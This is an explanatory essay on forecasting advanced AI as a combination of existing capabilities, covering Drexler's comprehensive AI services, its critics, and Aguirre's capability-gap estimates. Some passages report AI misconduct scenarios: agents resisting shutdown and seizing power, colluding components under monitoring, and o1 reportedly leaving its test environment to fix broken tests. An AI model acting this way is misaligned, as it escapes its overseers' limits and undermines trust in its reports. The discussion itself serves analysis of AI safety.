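# Compositional models of advanced AI as combinations of existing capabilities

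## What a compositional model of advanced AI assumes

A compositional model of advanced AI describes a future AI system as a combination of capabilities that existing systems already have. Each ability in the description, such as planning, memory or the use of software tools, is a component capability. People who use such a model take abilities that anyone can observe now, suppose that developers combine them, and work out what the combined system could do, without trying to guess future discoveries. The approach is used in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system able to do the cognitive tasks that humans can do, and in safety testing, where evaluators often measure dangerous abilities one at a time. The main alternative is to expect a paradigm shift, a change to a new architecture or training method that would make present systems a poor guide to later ones.

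Suppose a user asks an AI research assistant which of five cities has had the fastest rise in rents over ten years. The assistant uses language understanding to turn the question into search queries, search to find relevant pages, and language understanding again to extract the figures. It uses code execution, the ability to write and run a short program, to compute the growth rates, and memory to keep the figures for the first city while it works on the fifth. Commercial products already offer all four abilities in some form. A compositional model of the assistant consists of these abilities and an account of how they connect.

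### Models, training and harnesses

Such an assistant is built around a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes today's leading models as neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training sets these strengths, which are numbers called weights. Over billions or trillions of examples, an algorithm measures how far the model's output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Large language models (LLMs), the usual core of a research assistant, first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, in a stage called pre-training.

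Post-training then refines the model. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, so the weights shift towards whatever earned the reward. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers have used such methods to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before answering.

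A model by itself only turns an input into an output. The harness is the software around the model that manages its memory, tools and sequence of calls. Bengio and colleagues call much the same thing scaffolding. To illustrate the difference between a model and a system, they contrast GPT-5, which is a model, with ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lists the programming tools Claude Code and Codex CLI among the standard harnesses.

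An agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps to complete a task. It is usually a model and a harness running in a loop. The model's output specifies an action, the harness carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input.

### Where capabilities combine

Capabilities can be combined inside one trained network. A model trained on both statistical tables and computer programs may extract the rents and write the growth calculation in a single response, although no programmer linked the two skills. Capabilities can also be combined in a harness, which passes search results to the model, sends the model's program to an interpreter and saves the figures in a file. They can also be combined among agents. An orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, could give each city to a different agent and collect five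 answers.

Real systems combine capabilities in all of these ways. Where the capabilities are combined determines who can find a fault and how hard it is to fix. In a harness or among agents, the connections between capabilities are mostly text and files that a person can open and a programmer can change in an afternoon. Inside a network, the connection is somewhere in the weights, and changing it generally requires more training.

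### Three assumptions

The existence assumption is that some system has already shown each component capability at the level required, and the required level is easy to overlook. Someone might count "memory" as an existing capability for the research assistant because current models accept very long inputs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, separates context length (how much text a model can attend to at once) from memory (whether information persists across steps or sessions), and notes that a system can have a huge context window and no persistent memory. If the job is to follow rents for a year and correct last spring's figures when a city revises them, the assistant needs persistent memory, which a long context window doesn't provide. The existence assumption then fails even if search, language understanding and code execution are flawless.

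The model also assumes coverage, meaning that the listed components are together enough. Suppose the assistant searches, reads, computes and remembers without error, and reports that rents rose fastest in a city whose statistics office switched halfway through the decade from counting all tenancies to counting only new ones. The list has no component for noticing that the figures from before and after the switch are not comparable. Gaps like this are hard to find in advance, since nobody can test an item that is absent from the list, and often only a failure in use reveals them. The developer can add the missing ability if some other system has it, but if none does, the corrected list fails the existence assumption.

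The integration assumption is that the components keep working when developers join them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that isolates this assumption. Language models were given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number, and added that number to a running total. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers or adding two numbers as separate tasks, but their accuracy fell over successive turns when they had to do both. When it had to answer without intermediate reasoning, Qwen3-32B, the best performer in the main test, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy was higher when models were given the numbers and only had to add them to the running total, but it still declined slowly. Sinha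 and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to keeping the total up to date while doing something else.

In the rent example, the equivalent would be an assistant that finds the right figure for the third city and applies the right formula, but uses an outdated number for the second city. *LongHorizon-Harness* likewise attributes the difficulty of long tasks to sustaining coherent progress across actions that depend on one another. *The Horizon Gap* makes the related argument that no single component determines whether a long task succeeds.

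One could also read the running-total result as a coverage failure, with "keeping track of a changing state" missing from the list of components. Both readings are fair, and the choice depends on how finely one divides the capabilities. If the only component is "produces sound research reports", there is nothing to integrate, and the argument depends entirely on the assumption that this component exists. Components as small as "predicts the next word" and "fetches a page" trivially exist, so the argument then depends entirely on the assumption that they can be integrated. A compositional model can therefore look well supported merely because its author chose a convenient level of detail. The useful level is one at which somebody has measured the parts and can also measure the whole.

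### What the model need not assume

A compositional model doesn't require the unitary agent that often appears in discussions of advanced AI, a single system that holds all the relevant capabilities and pursues goals as one actor. In Eric Drexler's services model, many separate services take its place. The system also doesn't need goals of its own. In the research assistant example, the user's question about rents provides the only purpose needed. Consciousness isn't required either. In Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre includes sentience in a table of human traits that AI systems lack or barely have, but says that a system could advance AI development without it. The model also doesn't require a particular architecture or self-modification, in the sense of a system rewriting its own weights.

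Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a definition of "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that shows how much a description can leave open. He has in mind an AI model that is probably similar in form to today's LLMs, but he allows that it might have a different architecture, might consist of several interacting models and might come out of a different kind of training. What he fixes is a list of properties:

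- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It has every interface available to a person who works remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access.
- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and complete them autonomously, asking for clarification where necessary.
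- It has no body, but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work.

Amodei summarizes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His list does not include consciousness, and the AI's tasks come from outside. He expects powerful AI will probably help create still more powerful AI, but he says so in a footnote and does not make it part of the definition. In another footnote, he leaves open whether intelligence is one general ability or a collection of separate ones. A compositional model should not have to settle that dispute either.

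The definition is not yet a compositional model, because Amodei does not claim that the listed properties already exist in separate systems. Turning it into one would require checking which systems have shown each property, and at what level. For example, some agents can already operate a browser, but the answer to whether any can work for weeks to the standard of a capable employee changes from year to year. The definition itself has not needed revision. Amodei repeated it in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) covered in January 2026 together with his estimate that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years.

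### How strong a claim

People who use compositional models make claims of different strengths. The most modest is that developers could build the system without any new invention, which sets a lower bound on what is possible. One workable arrangement of existing parts, however clumsy or expensive, is enough to establish this bound, and later discoveries cannot refute it because a new invention only adds to what developers can build. The claim is close to what Paul Christiano calls prosaic AGI, meaning AGI that involves no fundamentally new idea about intelligence. But the bound depends on all three assumptions. Aguirre is confident that larger versions of present systems and known techniques will go most of the way to broadly above-human intelligence, yet he concedes in his essay for Keep the Future Human that some core cognitive capabilities might require new techniques. If even one does,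 the bound fails for any system that needs that capability.

A stronger claim is that the combination is a useful working model, meaning that future systems will resemble it closely enough for people who plan around it to make good decisions. This claim is about what will exist as well as what is feasible, and whether it holds depends on what the model is used for. A security team that prepares for an agent with search, code execution and memory may prepare well even if the real system has an unfamiliar architecture. The same description could be useless for predicting the system's running costs.

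The strongest version holds that combining existing capabilities is the best description of how advanced AI will be built. Defending it requires comparing combination with alternatives, including a paradigm shift, and predicting what developers will choose as well as what they could do. If someone assembled the research assistant tomorrow from four off-the-shelf parts, that would prove the lower bound. It would be weak evidence that the leading assistant of 2030 will have those parts, because by then a company may have trained a single network that does the whole job in a way nobody would describe as search plus memory. Much confusion comes from citing evidence for the modest claim as support for the strong one.

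### Errors in long chains

Combining reliable capabilities can still produce an unreliable system. If a task consists of $k$ independent steps and each succeeds with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^k$, which falls as steps are added. Aguirre gives the example of 20 steps that are each 97 per cent reliable. The whole task then succeeds only about half the time, since $0.97^{20}$ is about 0.54.

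| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 5% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The same table is encouraging when read down a column. Sinha and colleagues solve the formula for length and find that a system with per-step success rate $p$ can complete about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps with overall success rate $s$. For a 50 per cent chance of overall success, this gives roughly 23 steps when $p$ is 97 per cent, 69 when it is 99 per cent and 693 when it is 99.9 per cent. An improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps can therefore multiply the length of task that a system can complete.

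The formula assumes that a single error ruins the task, but checking and retrying relax that assumption. Let $c$ be the share of errors that a check catches, and allow one retry. A step then succeeds with probability $p + (1-p)cp$, provided that the check never rejects a correct result and the retry is as good as a fresh attempt. With $p$ at 97 per cent and a perfect check, the success rate rises to 99.91 per cent for each step and about 98 per cent for the 20-step task. With a check that catches half of the errors, the task's success rate reaches only about 73 per cent. The quality of the check therefore matters as much as the ability to retry, and it varies across the research assistant's parts. A program crash is easy to detect, but a rent figure from the wrong column looks like any other number. Some steps, such as sending an email, don't allow a second attempt.

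Voting can also catch errors, and it has worked on a very long chain of steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate agent, a fresh call to the small model GPT-4.1 mini with the strategy, the current position and the previous move as input. The system collected answers for each move until one led every other by three votes, discarding any that were too long or wrongly formatted because those were more often wrong. It completed the puzzle without an error.

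If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong answer, a rule that requires a lead of $d$ votes picks the right one with probability $1/(1+((1-p)/p)^d)$. With $p$ at 97 per cent and a lead of three, the chosen answer is wrong about three times in 100,000, and the 20-step task succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the computation needed stays manageable, although it rises steeply if each vote has to cover several moves instead of one.

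Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one and separate attempts don't share their mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues checked the second condition on 10,000 sampled moves and found none that two independent runs both got wrong, though one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. They also supplied the plan and divided it into steps themselves, and they treat finding a good division automatically as an open question. The result is strong evidence for integration when somebody already has a complete plan, but a question about rents in five cities doesn't come with one.

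In the running-total experiment, by contrast, voting brought only marginal gains, probably because each attempt started from the same conversation history, including earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in that history and found that later turns became less accurate as the number of wrong answers grew, so the steps were neither independent nor equally reliable. Asking the models to recheck their totals helped some of them early on, but the rechecking used up the context window, and other models made new arithmetic errors in the process. Qwen3 reasoning models, however, stayed accurate at the hundredth turn even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Training had changed how errors spread inside the network, without any voting. Cutting the visible history down to the last few turns also helped the models without reasoning, but that remedy suits a task where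 only the latest total matters, not one like research, where an assistant may need a footnote from the first page it opened.

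## Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* applies the compositional approach to AI systems far more capable than people. Drexler, an engineer known mainly for his work on nanotechnology, describes such systems as a growing collection of task-focused parts, which he calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS). Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Drexler therefore based his model on translation programs, image classifiers and game-playing systems, and it has since been tested on components he had not foreseen.

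Drexler was arguing against a view of AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularized in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In that view, a very capable AI is a single agent that picks whichever action scores highest under a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. If the function has no limit in time or scope, the agent has reason to gather resources, stop people from switching it off and improve itself, because these things help with almost any goal. Drexler accepts that reasoning but denies that highly capable AI has to take this form. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with him, points in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) to a parallel in nanotechnology, where Drexler advocated precise manufacturing instead of self-replicating machines.

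### Bounded tasks

A service carries out a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is machine translation, where a system translates a text and then stops. Drexler thinks a superhuman translator could benefit from deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, since people write about all of them, but he sees no reason why this knowledge would lead it to do anything but translate. If developers train it for quality and efficiency, any computing time it spends on other projects counts against it, so training tends to remove such projects. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who corresponded with Drexler about the report, compared this to vehicle design. Engineers optimise a racing car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, and neither process produces a vehicle that is good at everything.

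The argument is convincing for translation because the task ends when the text does. Much of the later dispute is about tasks with no end point, such as running a company well.

Drexler defines a service by what it does rather than how it is built, much as a programmer can specify what a module must return without specifying its internals. A complex service can consist of simpler ones, and some services only coordinate others. The term is therefore broad enough to cover both an image classifier and a system that advises a government on strategy. Ngo worries that Drexler has replaced the fuzzy notion of AGI with an equally fuzzy notion of "service", which makes sense for present technology but may not for much more powerful systems.

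### The service of making services

Drexler treats developing new services as a task that services can themselves perform, so a collection of narrow services can expand to cover tasks that none of them covers yet. Suppose a port wants software that reads handwritten cargo lists, and none exists. The port describes its problem to a development service, which interprets the request, asks what languages the lists are in and suggests designs. Other services train and test a reader, monitor its performance at the dock, collect complaints from the clerks and produce an improved version. Drexler counts the ability to develop and coordinate services across all tasks as general intelligence, even though no single system has it. He calls the coverage "asymptotically" comprehensive, meaning that it gets closer to including every task but may never include them all.

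This is an ingenious way to handle the coverage assumption, because nobody has to list every component in advance if one component can supply the missing ones. But the whole argument depends on that component, and in 2019 nothing came close to it.

Drexler also proposes a way to find the right service for each task. A neural network can represent a request as a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar requests lie close together. If the services have positions in the same space, each covers a region of it. A question about a Portuguese lease falls near translation and contract law, and the system passes it to both. A request outside every region goes to the services that develop new services. The method's weakness is that requests can look alike but need different things. In the earlier example of the five cities, the question about rents would go to "statistics" whether or not one city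 had changed its counting method halfway through the decade.

### Learning and competence

In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler observes that people call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. Learning and doing go together in a human, but AI developers can separate them by training a system, fixing its weights and then deploying it. In the 2019 report's example of self-driving vehicles, a fleet can gather millions of miles of experience a day and a central process learns from the pooled data, so no individual car has to learn on the road. This separation is attractive for safety because engineers can test a fixed system at length before release and expect it not to change afterwards.

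Drexler applies the same separation to reinforcement learning. He treats reward as part of the process that adjusts a system during training, and denies that the trained system must therefore seek reward.

Shah thought this left out the difficult case, in which an AI system plans to seize power, reads textbooks on genetics or whatever else the plan requires, and acts only when it is confident of success. It could do this without trial and error and without any change to its weights. The separation of learning from competence therefore holds fairly well if learning means changing weights, but much less well for a system that can read, plan and keep notes. A model in a harness with persistent memory is, at least formally, such a system.

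### Automating AI research

Bostrom and others had imagined an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rewrites itself, becomes better at rewriting itself and so accelerates away from human ability. Drexler keeps the acceleration and drops the self. His argument has three steps:

- Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
- The parts of AI research that machines do not yet perform are human tasks.
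- Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research, bit by bit.

The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the opening premise, which Drexler marks as a hypothesis. Someone who thinks present methods lack an essential ingredient will reject that premise. His evidence from 2019 was modest. It consisted of programs that searched for better network designs, training algorithms and training settings. People still had to define what each program searched through, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

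The process would be recursive because better tools produce better algorithms and training methods, which developers use to build better tools. Each stable system in this loop helps to build another rather than modifying itself, and the improvement takes place in the technology as a whole. Drexler also wants to keep applications out of the loop. Research on basic methods could run fast with little human guidance, but a system for a hospital or a bank needs guidance anyway, because people have to say what they want from it.

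Some readers thought Drexler was predicting less automation of AI research. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), human researchers would still have to apply the services' insights, and automating every part of AI research would be an eccentric project that nobody would choose first. This is hard to reconcile with the report, in which Drexler expects near-complete automation of research. His model is reassuring about who improves AI but gives no reason to expect slow improvement.

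### What the model leaves open about agents

Services can have agency in Drexler's model, which includes adaptive, task-focused agents among the products that a development service could supply. Drexler also expects that someone may build a dangerous unitary agent, and he hopes that strong security services will exist first.

Drexler denies that a large system of capable services must behave as a single agent. A voting example shows why. Suppose three planning services rank plans A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but if the system decides by majority, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function can describe those choices, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A.

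A system with no single utility function can still be harmful, and Drexler doesn't claim otherwise. The risks he lists are addictive products, economic disruption, the use of powerful services by criminals and hostile states, and services that help somebody build a dangerous agent. He also leaves open the research question of under what conditions agent-like behaviour might emerge from a system of services.

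Drexler argues that AI development already produces services, that this pattern can continue up to superhuman ability, and that high-level services will come before general agents. He also recommends that developers keep to this pattern because it allows more inspection, more competition between systems and more human control. If companies build general agents instead, his forecast will have failed, but his advice may be just as sound or more urgent. He connects the forecast to the advice by arguing that nobody would have a compelling practical reason to build a self-modifying general agent, since services could do everything useful that it could do.

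### Would an integrated system work better?

Ngo agreed with much of the forecast. He expected AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. For instance, a service might learn to imitate lawyers from court records without understanding law as they do. His main objection was that a very powerful service is hard to make safe by itself, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

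Ngo gave the essay he was writing as an example. It required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote, and he couldn't see how to divide that work between an understanding service and an essay-writing service. The brain may well be modular, but nobody specified what its modules do. If any useful part counts as a service, then the lobes of the brain are services too, and the model gives no reason to expect extra safety. Many tasks also require the same abilities, so it is efficient to put those abilities in one system that learns new tasks quickly. If the parts stay separate, something must combine them for unfamiliar tasks. Ngo calls this an overseer service. It would need broad knowledge, superhuman planning and the freedom to follow complicated plans however long they take, and it is hard to say in what sense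 such a service remains bounded.

Shah raised a similar objection based on the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task from input to output had displaced systems that people had divided into stages. He predicted that for any given task, an integrated system would eventually outperform a modular one, given enough data, computing power and model size, though he granted that modular systems would cope better with unfamiliar conditions. In his later version of this view, modular systems handle the hardest tasks of the day, integrated systems gradually take these over, and developers then use modular systems for harder tasks.

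In his correspondence with Shah, Drexler replied that integration looks simple only because the mechanism is hidden inside a neural network. The same mechanism could also link separate services. Services could exchange vectors instead of sentences, and developers could train together services that often worked together. He also doubted that broad ability requires many direct links. Organic chemistry, ancient Greek and traffic planning have little to do with one another, and a system that covers all of them looks more like a wide network of short chains than one long process that could be trained end to end.

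Shah answers that services become harder for people to inspect when they exchange opaque vectors and train together. This seems to me the strongest point in the exchange.

Drexler's services can match the performance of an integrated system this way, but each step towards that makes them less transparent, and he recommends services for their transparency.

Wei Dai, another participant in the 2019 discussion, asked why nobody would create an AGI by connecting a service that makes plans to one that executes them and giving the pair internet access. Drexler's report relies on the claim that a general agent needs conceptual breakthroughs that services do not. Shah first answered that both services would still be bounded, since the planner might think for an hour and stop. Wei Dai replied that an hour's thinking about how to cure cancer could produce a plan that involves deceiving or killing people.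 Shah conceded this and made a weaker argument, that the danger now lies in a written plan, which a person or another service can check. This safeguard works only if someone arranges the check, and a developer in a hurry could skip it.

### Would people want agents anyway?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already made the economic case for agent AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In his terms, a tool AI only informs or advises, while an agent AI acts. People ask Google Maps for a route because they want to get somewhere, so a car that takes them there is worth more to them than directions.

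Human approval also costs time. Branwen uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time and the machine's part becomes $m$ times faster, the whole process becomes

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/m}$$

times faster, which can never exceed $1/h$. When the person takes half the time, as in his example of an overseen trading algorithm, even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the speed. The pressure also grows as machines improve. A six-minute check is a tenth of an hour's work, but once the machine does its 54 minutes a hundred times faster, the check takes up 92 per cent of what remains.

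Ngo argues that the same pressure applies to chief executives. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategy, or on another system's execution of it, no longer has a role. The company may then merge the services into one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

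In his 2019 reply, Drexler separates tactics from strategy. He argues that competition gives leaders little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, and that human guidance adds value in design work because it makes the product fit what people want. Comparing the time taken to decide with the time taken to act partly supports him. A minister who spends a day choosing between plans that will take five years to carry out causes no noticeable delay. In trading or on a battlefield, where decisions must be made quickly, the same comparison favours Branwen.

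Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do everything a tool can by choosing not to act, so with enough data it should never do worse. A system also learns better when it can choose which examples to study, how long to compute, and which parts of an input to attend to. But Branwen counts all of these choices as actions, and by that standard a translation network that concentrates on the important words is already somewhat agentic. Drexler could accept that these choices are useful and assign each one to a service. The argument doesn't show that a capable system needs lasting goals of its own.

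Alexander left open a related question, whether developers might find agents easier to train than services. If the best way to give systems common sense was to let them teach themselves in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo had taught itself Go, they might also develop something like an animal's drives. Language models soon provided a partial answer, because they acquired broad knowledge by predicting text.

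### Drexler's review of 2023

Drexler revisited the report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He found that its abstract model fitted quite well, although the technology had "diverged far from anything" he had anticipated. His comments on individual claims are more mixed.

| Claim in 2019 | Drexler's comment in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI improves AI without any self-modifying system | Fits so far: language models generate training data for other language models. Strongly recursive research has not occurred. |
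| Learning and competence are separable | Stronger than before: models learn from text without acting |
| Specialised systems provide specialised services | One general model provides many services, and developers then adapt it to particular roles |
| AI systems can predict human approval | This has happened, and developers can use it to guide other systems |
| General agents are more complex than services | Language models weaken this argument significantly, though not decisively |
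| General agents offer no compelling value | Services still reduce their value, but agents are easier to reach than he had thought, and their development seems likely |

The most significant concession is about specialised systems. A single model could translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions, whereas many readers of the report had expected developers to train a separate model for every task in the economy. Drexler argues in defence that generality makes specialisation easier, because a developer can narrow a general model with further training or a written instruction. By his functional definition, these are still separate services even when the same weights provide them all.

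That defence is legitimate, since he had always separated what a service does from how it works, but it gives up much of his original case. Drexler had expected services to come first partly because combining diverse abilities in one autonomous agent would be complicated. Pre-training, however, put many abilities into one network at once. Connecting that network to tools and running it in a loop is ordinary programming, which is close to what Wei Dai had suggested.

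Drexler also acknowledged that language models were "far from reassuring" about goals. A model with no lasting aims can still imitate a character who has them, including one who plans to conquer the world. He took comfort, however, in how little trial and error in simulated environments the models had needed. This is less reassuring now, because developers use reinforcement learning extensively after pre-training.

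### Open agency

By 2023 Drexler had proposed a more definite structure than a collection of services covering different tasks. He calls it an open agency, as opposed to a unitary agent, and models it on how organisations carry out large projects. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which reviews two years and 27 essays of his series on the prospects for AI, gives the current version.

A coastal city that wants protection from floods, for example, could have several AI models propose plans, compete to improve them and criticise one another's. City officials would choose a plan after other AI systems pointed out problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems would then carry out limited tasks, such as modelling tides or ordering steel, each with a fixed budget and fixed authority. Further systems would measure the results, and the officials would revise the plan or the aim itself. No component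 would need an open-ended goal, although the project might last for decades. Drexler thinks this structure also removes the problem of getting an AI system to accept correction, because every plan includes revision from the start.

One worry is that the components might collude. Drexler replies that collusion requires cooperation towards a shared improper goal, and that an open agency has its components compete with, criticise and monitor each other. In the earlier report he had also recommended giving components different knowledge and giving critics no memory of past dealings. In his view, people can then trust the system because of its structure, even when individual components are unreliable.

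As in Meyerson and colleagues' voting scheme, the components must not share their mistakes. Every move in the Towers of Hanoi can be checked against a known right answer, but no such answer exists for a flood plan. If the planner, the critic and the monitor are copies of one model with different instructions, they may all miss the same flaw without colluding. Developers have to pay for the diversity Drexler needs, and his essay includes no experiment showing how much is enough.

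In the newer essays, Drexler now explicitly analyzes what people could do under certain conditions rather than predicting what they will do. This makes him harder to refute but less useful as a forecaster. *AI Prospects*, an overview of the series, extends the compositional idea beyond AI, arguing that no single development will bring both abundance and security, but several in combination might. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to the essays, lists when people might still want agents among the questions he has underexplored, and his critics have been asking that question since 2019.

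### The predictions in late 2026

Drexler's prediction about the form of AI products has held up best. Many products now combine several components in a harness, and Drexler can fairly say that orchestration has become central. Developers still mostly train a model and then deploy it with fixed weights. Coding agents such as Claude Code, which write and test new programs on request, are also a recognisable but incomplete version of Drexler's service that creates other services. Later work on patchwork AGI cites Drexler and takes up the idea that general ability may belong to a network of agents.

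Drexler's expectation that components would be specialised has proved wrong, as he says himself. The parts of a present-day system are often the same general model in different roles, so services are separated more by their instructions and permissions than by their abilities. A translation program from 2019 could not have planned a cyberattack whatever anyone typed into it, whereas a general model told to translate still has its other abilities.

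The claim about incentives has fared badly too, at least in its broad form. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them and it makes business sense. Drexler can answer that these companies mostly sell agents for tasks that a user sets, which his model always allowed, and that customers are still not asking for a self-modifying agent with its own unlimited goals. That is a fair reading of the 2019 text, but it makes the forecast much narrower than it seemed at the time.

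Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement also describes how OpenAI's o1 model, while being tested, got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The task was limited and had a clear end, but o1 went beyond the limits its testers had in mind. Drexler's argument that bounded tasks give no reason for open-ended ambition may be right and still not cover this case, since a system can overstep its limits while pursuing a modest goal. He classes such failures as problems of engineering and governance. Solving them takes enforced permissions and monitoring as well as a well-defined task.

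General models most seriously weaken Drexler's account of the order in which services and agents would arrive. In 2019 he hoped for a period in which people would have very capable services but no comparably capable agents, and could use that time to prepare defences. Wei Dai doubted there would be such a period, because anyone with the services could assemble the agent. One general model can now supply both, so an advance in the services available to defenders is usually an advance in agents too. Any head start for defenders therefore has to come from decisions about who gets access first.

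## Lists of the capabilities that AI still lacks

Drexler dealt with missing components by imagining a service that would build them on request. Other writers have tried to name them in advance by listing the human abilities that current AI systems lack and asking how hard each would be to add. In 2025, Anthony Aguirre estimated the chance that known methods will supply each missing ability on his list. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored two OpenAI models on ten abilities that psychologists measure in people.

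### Aguirre's fifteen gaps

Aguirre's table, in his essay for Keep the Future Human, contains 15 abilities in which the AI systems of mid-2024 fell short of human experts. For each ability he estimates the likelihood of three routes to human level: scaling up present methods, combining them with techniques that researchers already know, and developing new techniques. The figures are his own judgement. He gives a short reason for each but no calculation. Six of the rows are:

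| Ability | Scaling | Known techniques | New techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Planning | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Truth-grounding (not making things up) | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Learning and memory | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| World models | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Agency | 5% | 90% | 5% |

The figures in the reasoning row add up to 105 per cent. Aguirre revised the row after the first reasoning models appeared and now regards reasoning as essentially solved, so he may have raised one figure without lowering another. The other nine abilities are flexible problem-solving, abstraction, self-direction, self-reference, self-awareness, embodied intelligence, processing several senses at once, originality and sentience.

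Known techniques get the largest share in 11 of the 15 rows. Scaling gets only 5 per cent for memory and for agency, so on Aguirre's numbers there is at most a 5 per cent chance that scaling alone closes every gap. His forecast is compositional because he thinks most of the missing parts exist somewhere in AI research, but developers have yet to build them into large general models. In a paper version of the essay, Aguirre writes that lagging abilities such as planning and continual learning "all exist at some level" in present systems. A compositional model depends on the much stronger condition that they exist at the level the job requires.

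### Multiplying the rows

Aguirre concludes from the table that AI is "quite on-track" for broadly above-human intelligence through scaling or known techniques. The table rarely gives any single ability more than a 20 per cent chance of needing a new technique. But the conclusion fails if even one ability needs one, so the relevant figure is the chance that none of them does.

Sentience can be left out, because Aguirre doesn't think powerful AI requires it. Of the other 14 rows, four give new techniques a 5 per cent chance, four give 10 per cent, three give 15 per cent, and the remaining rows give 20, 25 and 30 per cent. If the rows are independent, the chance that no ability needs a new technique is

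$$0.95^4 \times 0.90^4 \times 0.85^3 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 \times 0.70 \approx 0.14.$$

That is 14 per cent, which few people would call on track. Removing self-direction and every row after it leaves eight rows, from reasoning to agency, and raises the figure to about 35 per cent. Removing world models as well raises it to 50 per cent.

The independence assumption causes most of the error, as two rows of the table show. Learning and memory have a 15 per cent chance of needing a new technique, and world models have a 30 per cent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that neither needs one is 0.85 × 0.70, or about 60 per cent. But Aguirre connects them in the table's notes because people update their picture of the world by learning. If anything that blocks learning also blocks world models, the 15 per cent lies entirely inside the 30 per cent, and the chance that neither needs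 a new technique is 70 per cent.

If all 14 rows are perfectly correlated, the result is also 70 per cent, because world models are the hardest row and known techniques that can supply them can also supply everything else. The true figure is presumably between 14 and 70 per cent. In a standard statistical model where one hidden factor gives the difficulties of any two rows a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 43 per cent.

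The expected number of abilities that need something new is the sum of the last column, 1.8 of the 14, whether or not the rows are correlated. If the rows are independent, there will probably be one or two isolated gaps. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 70 per cent chance of no gaps and a 30 per cent chance that abilities fail together, six of them on average. Such a joint failure would look as if present methods lacked a single basic ingredient, as advocates of a new paradigm expect.

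Aguirre anticipates part of this objection. He notes that the abilities are not independent, because an increase in one usually comes with increases in others. That is a good reason to reject the 14 per cent figure. Another is that the product depends on how finely he divided the list, since splitting one row into two independent rows lowers it even if AI hasn't changed. But accounting for the dependence between abilities can't raise the result above 70 per cent.

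Aguirre also notes that AI could advance AI development without all of the listed abilities. This supports using the shorter list for an AI researcher, but gives little reason to use it for AGI as he defines it. He takes AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence", and his list of the abilities it would involve includes 13 of the 14, omitting only reasoning, which he considers solved.

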